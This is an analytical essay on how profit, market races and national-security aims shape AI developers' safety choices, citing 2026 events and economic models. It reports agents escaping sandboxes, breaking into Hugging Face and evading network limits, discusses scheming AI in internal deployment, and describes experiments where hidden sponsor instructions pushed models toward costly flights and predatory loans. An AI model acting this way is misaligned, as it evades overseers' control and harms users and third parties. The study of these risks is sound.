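OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. By October it had more than 100,000 advertisers and offered advertising in 83 countries (The Information, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*). Its annualized advertising income rose from $1 billion in August to $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, though EconoTimes warns that this pace may not last. Even $3 billion is small beside the revenue OpenAI expects this year.

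OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that advertisements must not influence answers and that the company does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. OpenAI chooses advertisements based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to advertisements, and it labels them and shows them apart from the answer (OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026)). It does not show advertisements to users it believes are under 18, or allow them near topics such as health, mental health or politics. Keeping advertisements away from these topics removes a direct reason to prolong the conversations in which flattery could do most damage, though those conversations may still build a habit of using the product.

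Several experiments show what could happen if a company let sponsors influence its AI's answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site with sponsorship deals, and most of them recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment with ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other cost $500 to $700, on comparable schedules. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the OpenAI models did so in 53%.

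In another test, a user in financial distress asked for help, and the model had instructions to promote lenders that offer small, very expensive loans. The two OpenAI models promoted these lenders in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 96% of trials.

Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate of recommending the sponsored flight fell to 1% for the open models and to zero for the OpenAI models. This should help people who already suspect the assistant of bias, but it will do little for someone in debt who doesn't know that a lender has paid for the advice.

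The effect on buyers also appears to be large. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose an e-book through an ordinary search engine or a chatbot, after secretly marking a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. The chatbot's persuasion nearly tripled the rate at which people picked sponsored books. Choosing a free e-book is low-stakes, so people may resist more when spending their own money on something expensive.

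These experiments resemble a business installing a model to serve its own customers. They did not test ChatGPT's actual advertisements, which OpenAI keeps separate from the answers. But they show that this separation is easy to remove, since a few sentences of hidden instructions were enough, without any retraining. ChatGPT's users rely on a company policy for protection. If OpenAI broke its public promise, it could be sued for deceiving consumers, but only if someone outside the company found out.

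### What customers gain

Profit has also given companies a reason to build products that people find useful and to offer them cheaply. More than 1 billion people were using ChatGPT each week by August 2026, twice as many as in April 2025. Many of them use a free version, which advertising helps to fund. OpenAI introduced its $8 subscription in 171 countries before bringing it to the United States. Free users can turn off advertisements in exchange for fewer messages a day, and the $20 and $200 subscriptions have no advertisements.

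Competition for users can also override the search for revenue, at least for a while. On 2 December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issued a "code red", postponing advertising and several other projects so that staff could improve ChatGPT (PPC Land). Management evidently thought a weak product was more dangerous than a delay in advertising. The company announced its advertising plans six weeks later, so the pressure delayed its pursuit of advertising revenue but did not end it.

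Economists measure what customers gain as consumer surplus, the most a person would pay for something minus what they actually pay. Revenue figures exclude this gain, almost entirely when the product is free. If, hypothetically, a billion users each valued ChatGPT at $3 a month more than they pay, the surplus would be $36 billion a year, about the same as OpenAI's projected revenue for 2026. Researchers can estimate the actual surplus by offering people different sums to give up a service for a month and seeing who accepts.

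Such an estimate relies on users' own judgement of what a product is worth to them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants placed a higher value on the answers that made them less likely to apologise, and a surplus calculation would count that preference as a benefit. The calculation works better for translation or programming, where people find out whether the help was any good.

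Commercial AI has given many people access to its benefits, but that access is unequal, since the top subscription costs 25 times as much as the cheapest one. And people who can't pay have access only as long as the company finds them worth serving, whether as future subscribers or as an audience for advertisers.

### When to delay a release

Customers have some bargaining power with a company, but the victims of external harm may never have used its product. The company will take their losses into account only to the extent that someone makes it pay for them.

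Suppose a company could find and fix a dangerous fault by delaying a release for a month, at a cost of $200 million in lost profit. Let *p* be the chance that the fault causes an accident, *H* the harm to other people, *s* the share of that harm that the company would have to pay, and *V* the value of the whole company. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose their investment but do not have to cover the company's remaining debts. The most they can lose is therefore *V*. A company that cares only about its shareholders will delay if

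p × (the smaller of sH and V) > $200 million.

The table applies this rule to a company worth $500 billion. The three accidents differ greatly in size, but each has the same expected cost to society.

| Possible accident | Society's expected loss | Company's expected loss if it pays 10% of the harm | Company's expected loss if it owes all of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $10 billion in harm | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
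| 1% chance of $100 billion in harm | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 0.01% chance of $10 trillion in harm | $1 billion | $50 million | $50 million |

Society should prefer the delay in every row, unless customers would lose more than $800 million by waiting. A company that expected to pay for 10% of the harm would release the product in every case. For the two smaller accidents, courts could change its decision by making it pay for more than 20% of the harm. They could not change it for the largest accident, because even losing the entire company has an expected cost to shareholders of only $50 million. The company would have to be worth more than $2 trillion for that risk to make its shareholders prefer the delay.

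Liability can also make a company too cautious. Suppose delaying a product by a month would prevent $300 million in expected harm but cost the company $200 million and its customers $400 million. A company liable for all of the harm would choose the delay, even though society would lose $600 million to avoid $300 million in harm. The risk of excessive caution is greatest for free and cheap products, because their maker keeps little of the benefit but would pay for all of the damage.

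The calculation assumes that managers act only in the shareholders' interests. But executives have consciences, and they would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else. They may also believe their own product is safer than outsiders think, which would lower the *p* they use.

### Liability, insurance and reputation

The share of harm a company expects to pay for depends partly on the legal rule. In an ordinary negligence claim, victims must prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused their injury. That is hard when the company holds the evidence and nobody fully understands why the model acted as it did. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they must still show what caused the harm.

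Florida is trying both approaches. In June 2026 it sued OpenAI and Altman for negligence and strict liability, among other claims, and asked for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land (2026)). The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI and Altman put speed to market and commercial gain ahead of users' safety, and released a product that encourages self-harm and violence. Suing Altman personally puts his own assets at risk as well as the company's, because limited liability protects shareholders from a company's debts but doesn't excuse individuals from their own wrongdoing. Personal liability could make an executive more careful, although no private fortune would cover much of a $10 trillion loss.

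Insurance turns a possible future loss into a yearly premium. An insurer that understands the risk will charge a careless company more, and it can refuse cover until the company runs certain tests. Insurers price car accidents well because they have millions of claims to learn from. They have no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and they cap their payouts because one huge claim could bankrupt them. If an insurer can't tell careful companies from careless ones, insurance may even weaken the incentive to be careful, since a company pays the same premium however it behaves.

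Damage to a company's reputation can change its behaviour faster than a court can, as the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update showed. This depends on customers learning about the harm, blaming one company for it and having a better alternative. Like paying damages, losing reputation hurts shareholders by lowering the company's value, so it can't increase the most they could lose. For the largest harms, a government that wants to change a company's decision to release a system has to act before the release, by requiring tests or a licence.

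### The July 2026 incident and California's suit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over this and other incidents on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI had told Bonta's office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

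Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that the company misled the public about its safety (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also says that California is singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The court has not ruled on the allegations.

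Whatever the court decides, the incident is a case of external harm, because Hugging Face had not bought the models that attacked it. It also happened where customers have the least influence. According to California, OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it sells but omits or removes them during training and experiments. Researchers may need to do this to learn what a model can do without restraints. But they must then rely on containment, and customers can't tell from the finished product how good that containment was.

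The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If the court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by one defendant, the total would be $200,000, which OpenAI earns in about three minutes at its projected rate for 2026. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million Californians, the total would be $2.5 billion. A company that can't predict which total it faces will find it hard to decide how much to spend on safety.

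California is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its conduct and to restore money that people and organisations lost. An order could matter more than a fine, because the company would have to change its practices even where ignoring the risk was cheaper. But the judge would need to write an order that covers tests nobody has designed yet, and Hart and colleagues found the same difficulty in contracts.

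OpenAI's point about other laboratories is a somewhat reasonable complaint about fairness, since penalizing one company leaves its rivals free to take the same risks. If every large developer sometimes loses control of its agents, reputation may do little to discourage these risks, because a worried customer has no obviously safer supplier and a developer that slowed down alone could fall behind.

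The suit may also discourage openness. California accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and a company that expects to pay for each incident it admits has a reason to admit fewer. Lower penalties for companies that report incidents promptly and completely would weaken that reason, as long as concealing incidents still cost much more.

If the agents had belonged to a federal laboratory, California would have had much less power to act. The US government is generally immune from lawsuits unless Congress has allowed them, so a state attorney general could not simply have demanded the same penalties. The laboratory's managers would have had no sales to protect, but Hugging Face might have had to rely on federal officials to investigate their own colleagues.

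## How the pursuit of market dominance affects safety and power

The leading AI developers spend much more on research than they would if they cared only about this year's profit, because they also want a position that later rivals could not challenge. A company focused only on this year's profit would sell its existing models, raise prices where customers had no good alternative, and train a new model only when sales began to slip. A company seeking dominance can sensibly lose money for years to achieve it. Dominance should eventually bring profit, but it would also give the company power over customers, competitors and even governments, and the race to achieve it gives companies further reasons to neglect safety.

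### What makes a lead valuable

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, which favours large companies. If training costs $10 billion, a company with 100 million subscribers has to recover $100 from each, while a company with 1 billion has to recover only $10. The larger company can charge less, or spend the difference on more chips and a better model. It also sees more of its model's failures, which helps it train the next one.

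Computing power is scarce, so every developer must divide it between customers and research. In September 2026, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 tier because of heavy use of a new model (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which a company uses 19% of its computing power to serve customers and 64% to develop more capable models. A company that divided its computing power this way while turning away paying customers would be putting its future position ahead of present sales.

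Dominance also depends on how easily customers can leave. Most businesses can still switch AI suppliers fairly easily. Switching will get harder if an AI system holds years of a firm's records, runs its daily procedures and works with software that the staff built around one model's behavior. The seller could then raise prices or relax its safeguards without losing many customers.

AI may also speed up the leader's research. AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Suppose a company three months ahead of its rival reaches the point where AI doubles the speed of its research. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made six months' worth of progress at the old speed. The rival is still three months behind, but the gap in capability between their models has doubled. If research kept accelerating,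 a small lead could become overwhelming.

No company has gained a large lead so far. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 2026 passage in which Dario Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These companies hope to become dominant or fear that a rival will, and this can shape their decisions even if none ever does.

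### Keeping the best model inside the company

A company that wants to dominate may gain more by using its best model than by selling it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment, meaning that a system is available only to the organisation that developed it. The most valuable use is probably to automate the work of AI researchers, whose labour is scarce and expensive. Keeping a model private also avoids showing competitors what is possible. Stix and colleagues think that companies may release less as they approach AGI and could keep some systems internal permanently.

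Keeping a model for internal use would weaken the commercial case for trusting companies. Customers couldn't benefit from the model, complain about its behaviour or switch to a safer one. The company would still fear an accident, but the model's only users would be employees, who have a stake in the company's success.

Stix and colleagues worry most about two outcomes. In the first, a company unknowingly uses a scheming AI, one that covertly pursues its own goals, to design later models or even do safety research. The AI could gain access to more and more resources before anyone noticed. In the second, the company itself gathers enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions, while outsiders don't know what its best system can do.

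Internal use can be safer than immediate release because it keeps a powerful model away from criminals and gives staff time to find faults. But if staff use the model to build its successor, a fault may spread to the successor before testing is finished. Stix and colleagues recommend limits on who may use such a model, a board to oversee its use, and confidential reports to selected government agencies. They reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most, the word "deploy" could cover internal use. Regulators and courts would have to settle whether it does.

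### The two-team race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition reduces safety. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

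A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ (delta). Once the leader has chosen its safety level *s*, the follower has two options:

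- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower's expected payoff is *s(1 − e)*.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s − Δ*. It then wins, and succeeds with a probability of almost *s − Δ*.

The follower has no reason to overtake if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 1, its safety level is only 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and *e* = 0.5, its safety level is 0.4, and the risk falls to 60%.

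Both teams would prefer a safer race. At *e* = 0.5, the leader expects a payoff of 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If they agreed on complete safety, the leader would get 1 and the follower 0.5. But the follower could then cut its safety to just under 0.8 and expect a payoff of almost 0.8, so the agreement would need a way to catch and punish cheating.

For companies, *e* depends largely on what second place is worth. If several developers can share a profitable market, losing the race is disappointing but tolerable. If the winner's research accelerates until nobody can catch up, second place may be worth almost nothing, and *e* approaches 1. In this model, faster research therefore improves safety by widening the leader's lead but reduces it by making losing worse.

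### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table shows the results of their formulas for capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
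| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all of these cases except when skill matters much more than taking risks and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's strength, including its own. Each team then has to choose its precautions for a typical race, while a leader that sees a rival just behind it will cut them much further. This is an argument against publishing capability results, but secrecy has drawbacks that the formulas omit. Armstrong and colleagues note that it can hinder the trust that teams need to reach an agreement. It would also leave the public with less say.

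*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors, using a newer model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and a disaster becomes more likely. If there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

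Extra resources speed up AGI in every version of this model, but when there are few firms they also reduce the risk of disaster, because each firm can do more safety work. A government that acted on this result would allow mergers and perhaps subsidise the remaining firms.

Merging companies for the sake of safety would have serious drawbacks, since customers would have less choice and a handful of executives would have more power. In the table, when everyone's capability is known and *e* = 1, merging five teams into two lowers the risk from 83% to 67%, but halving the enmity between the five has almost exactly the same effect. Companies could instead reduce enmity by sharing safety discoveries, or by giving one another a stake in whichever of them wins. But states race too, and a merger or truce between American companies would do little to reduce enmity between the United States and China.

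### Whether safety can help a company win

Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions only slow a team down. In an early online discussion of their model, *AI arms race*, one reader objected that an AI must be somewhat safe to work in the real world. For example, customers won't buy an assistant that deletes their files.

Amodei goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top" by attracting better staff and some customers, which pushes competitors to copy its practices. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible because companies compete intensely for AI researchers.

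The race model can be adjusted for the case where better staff and extra sales offset part of the slowdown from precautions. If only a fraction *k* of the slowdown remains, a team's score becomes *c − ks*, and the same reasoning as before gives the leader a safety level of Δ/(ke). With *k* = 0.5, a lead Δ of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. If the gains offset the slowdown completely, *k* would be zero and the race would do no harm.

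The value of *k* should be low for reliability, which customers reward, and much higher for preventing harm to third parties. For a model that stays inside the company, recruits can apply more useful pressure than customers if they can learn what the company does internally.

Amodei also acknowledges a tension in his strategy. A company has more influence on its rivals when it is ahead, but staying ahead accelerates the whole field. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he had already concluded that investing in safety was not enough and that developers needed to slow the growth of capabilities.

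### A careful developer among unrestricted rivals

In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans concludes that a developer that puts safety ahead of profit could not limit the harm from competitors that don't. He assumes conditions that favor the careful developer: the risks of AGI are real, safe AGI products are possible, and some funders will pay for them even at the expense of profit. But for-profit firms can release unrestricted products that may cause harm.

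Once an unrestricted product is on sale, the careful developer can reduce the harm only by winning over that product's users, which Gans finds would be prohibitively expensive. Suppose there are a billion users, and a fifth of them would pay $10 a month more for an unrestricted product than for a safe one. The for-profit firm can cut its price until it barely covers its running costs. To win everyone over, the careful developer would have to charge $10 a month less than that. Unless it could tell the users apart, it would have to offer all of them the same price and would lose $120 billion a year, more than three times the revenue OpenAI expects for 2026. Even that price might not attract the most dangerous users, because a criminal who needs an unrestricted model would pay far more than $10 extra.

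A careful developer can't keep rivals out by building AGI first. It might threaten to undercut a for-profit rival by selling at a loss, but the threat isn't believable. The rival can work out that the careful developer won't bear those losses later, so it expects to find customers and goes ahead.

An earlier version of the paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, states that such a developer has "neither the incentive nor ability" to displace unrestricted products. The published version describes the obstacle as financial, which leaves more room for exceptions. Very rich funders might be able to displace unrestricted products in a small market, or where few people want them.

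The argument generously assumes that safe AGI is possible and that funders stay interested in safety. If either assumption is wrong, the careful developer does even worse. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* points out that losing that interest is a real possibility. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but Microsoft and the staff got him reinstated.

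It would be better to stop for-profit firms from selling unrestricted products without paying for the damage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also expects the market to go wrong without liability or a charge for the risk. In the example above, charging $10 a month for each user of an unrestricted product would cancel its price advantage, and the careful developer could compete without a subsidy. Gans's result is therefore a better argument for making rivals pay, or banning the worst products, than for giving up on careful companies. But it is a strong argument against relying on their good example alone.

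### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Both leading American developers held back some of their work in 2026, OpenAI after its own systems misbehaved. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company announced another pause in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal websites. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as problems emerged.

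The Chinese news report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) describes another incident, on 20 September, in which an agent got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot outside the sandbox. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff stepped in three minutes later. The company abandoned that training run. ChatGPT and the paid service for software developers kept working throughout, so the pause delayed research without reducing sales. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the pause ended on 1 October.

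Anthropic took precautions without an incident to prompt them. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files needed to copy it. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects and kept its current products on sale. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

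Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, described a six-week training delay as "very substantial" in such a close race, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. Its median estimate is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), who gives this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model and found that waiting periods also gain little time, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

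| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
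| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates come from closely related work, so their rough agreement is not strong confirmation. They also measure only time and leave out the work of a hundred engineers on security and alignment, which could do more for safety than the delay itself. Still, the figures suggest that Anthropic gave up much less of its lead than "six weeks" implies. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. Even on his optimistic assumption of six more generations of models before the critical point, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

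The race model fits this record fairly well. Companies with a small lead took precautions that gave up little of it, and both chief executives asked for a slowdown that would bind everyone. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but Siddiqui notes that such an agreement could be hard to reach. The record also fits Gans's conclusion, since Anthropic is asking for legislation and not trying to displace its competitors by itself. This is only a rough test, because Anthropic, unlike Gans's ideal developer, has shareholders who expect a return, and OpenAI has shown more restraint than his unrestricted firms.

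Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks and had fallen below their initial price of $83, rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors judged the decision. They may have admired the caution or agreed with the AI Futures Project that the delay would hardly matter.

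Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' findings about acting alone are more hopeful than either model's. They find that if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, because they have less to fear from easing off. But outsiders can't easily check what a company does with its chips. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage of its normal cycle. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and have an independent auditor verify the figures. That would make a promise to slow down more believable and make it harder for a rival to use another company's secrecy as an excuse.

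### Money in the 2026 midterms

A company that can't rely on beating its competitors may try to influence the rules for the industry. Most of the AI industry's election money in 2026 went through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The industry's super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

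The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, while Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of the money went to elections.

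The companies also lobby over the content of legislation. Amodei is asking Congress for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside AI companies, and limits on the speed of development. He wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, which is nearly the opposite of what Leading the Future wants. Bueno de Mesquita points out that limits on the whole industry relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, so such rules could also help Anthropic.

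The biggest fight was over one Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's main AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the networks grew cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost, as did most Republicans either network had backed in the closest races. Even Altman had said in October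 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The spending may still have had some effect. Many Republicans lost that night for reasons unrelated to AI. Money given to a candidate in a safe seat is unlikely to change the result, but it may get the donor a hearing later. Other legislators may also have noticed the consequences Bores faced for writing an AI law, although he told Sledge that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

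Voters could not always see who was paying. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to a summary of Sledge's analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A campaign finance watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

The industry could also afford to spend far more. The $79 million from both networks is about 0.2% of the revenue OpenAI projects for 2026, and Leading the Future still had just over $20 million left after the election. In 2026, rival AI companies and their investors funded both sides of the debate over regulation. If one company came to dominate the market, its opponents would have to find funding elsewhere.

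## How national security aims shape a government-run system

A government laboratory would depend on a legislature for money, rather than on customers or shareholders. Legislators would most likely fund it because they feared another country, so its managers would have to show that they were keeping the nation safe and ahead of its rivals. That duty would affect who could use the system, what the staff trained it to do and how much outsiders learned about it.

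### From the Manhattan Project to later designs

A government-run AGI project is usually compared to the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. The Pentagon could direct the work through contracts, much as it does with Boeing, without the government owning any of it. This would be a form of soft nationalization.

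The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea five months later. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as MeriTalk reported.

Later designs pay more attention to what could go wrong. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the government should take over AGI development, but describes how it could make such a project safer. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from an agreed list. Either the leaders or the technical staff could call an emergency pause. A board of experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model.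 Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American intelligence alert system. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

These rules would repair part of the chain of delegation, because a tester's worrying result would reach the people in charge. They would do less for the public, because voters would not see the warning and a president who thought a rival was close could still press the board to approve the next model. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the leaders to be able to give up the rush to AGI if they find they can't build it safely. That would be hard to do if Congress had founded the project to race.

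### The case for a government project

Security against theft is probably the strongest reason to involve the government. Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the capability without paying to develop it, and can remove the safeguards. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could hold out against Chinese intelligence if stealing the weights became its top priority. He thinks protection would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff, secure buildings and guards for the data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure a national project, concludes that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. Even if that is true, the government could provide vetting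 and guards to private laboratories instead of running them itself.

A public laboratory would also not need revenue, so delaying a model for six months would mainly mean paying six more months of salaries and electricity. Officials may take the largest harms more seriously too, because their government would have to deal with all of a $10 trillion accident at home, without limited liability to cap its loss.

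A government could stop other developers' work on AGI as well as its own. If Western development took place in one project, no domestic competitor could take advantage of a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US president might be able to use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, to take over the computing power other developers need, though lawyers dispute this.

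Aschenbrenner's political argument is that no chief executive should command what may become the world's most powerful weapon. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the US military, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed when first tested. This is persuasive up to a point, but courts and voters can restrain a project only if they know something about it.

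Aschenbrenner does not claim that the government would handle superintelligence well, but he thinks private companies would be even less prepared for it. American officials were slow to see the importance of the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about it in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding, worth about $135,000 today. The full-scale effort began in December 1941.

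### How a security mission would change the system

Managers who feared spies would limit what staff could publish and whom they could talk to. These limits would protect the public from some thefts, but they would also keep outside researchers from finding faults. Users helped expose the flattery in GPT-4o within days, but a secret model would have few users to notice such problems. The public would also lose most of its say, because people can't object to decisions they haven't heard about. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that racing between states encourages this secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder.

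Restricting access protects people more directly, because criminals can't misuse a model they can't get. But it also limits how widely the benefits spread. Aschenbrenner expects private companies to develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period is over, as Boeing used what it had learned from military bombers to build the 707 airliner. That could take a long time. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened in 1957, 12 years after the first atomic bomb. If medical uses of AGI were delayed that long, many people would die who could have been saved, and people in other countries might wait even longer.

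A security mission would also affect what the system is good at. Computing power used to search foreign networks for weaknesses can't be used to search for new drugs at the same time, and staff would train the model for the tasks that generals and intelligence officers value. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect a system built for military advantage to pursue goals on its own, which makes losing control of it more dangerous. Citizens would gain protection from foreign attack, but foreigners would be less safe, and a government could turn some of the same tools on its own population.

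Measuring success against a rival state would change a government-run system the most. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders believe that they have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if they don't. Leaders who consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction will go ahead, because that is the smaller risk.

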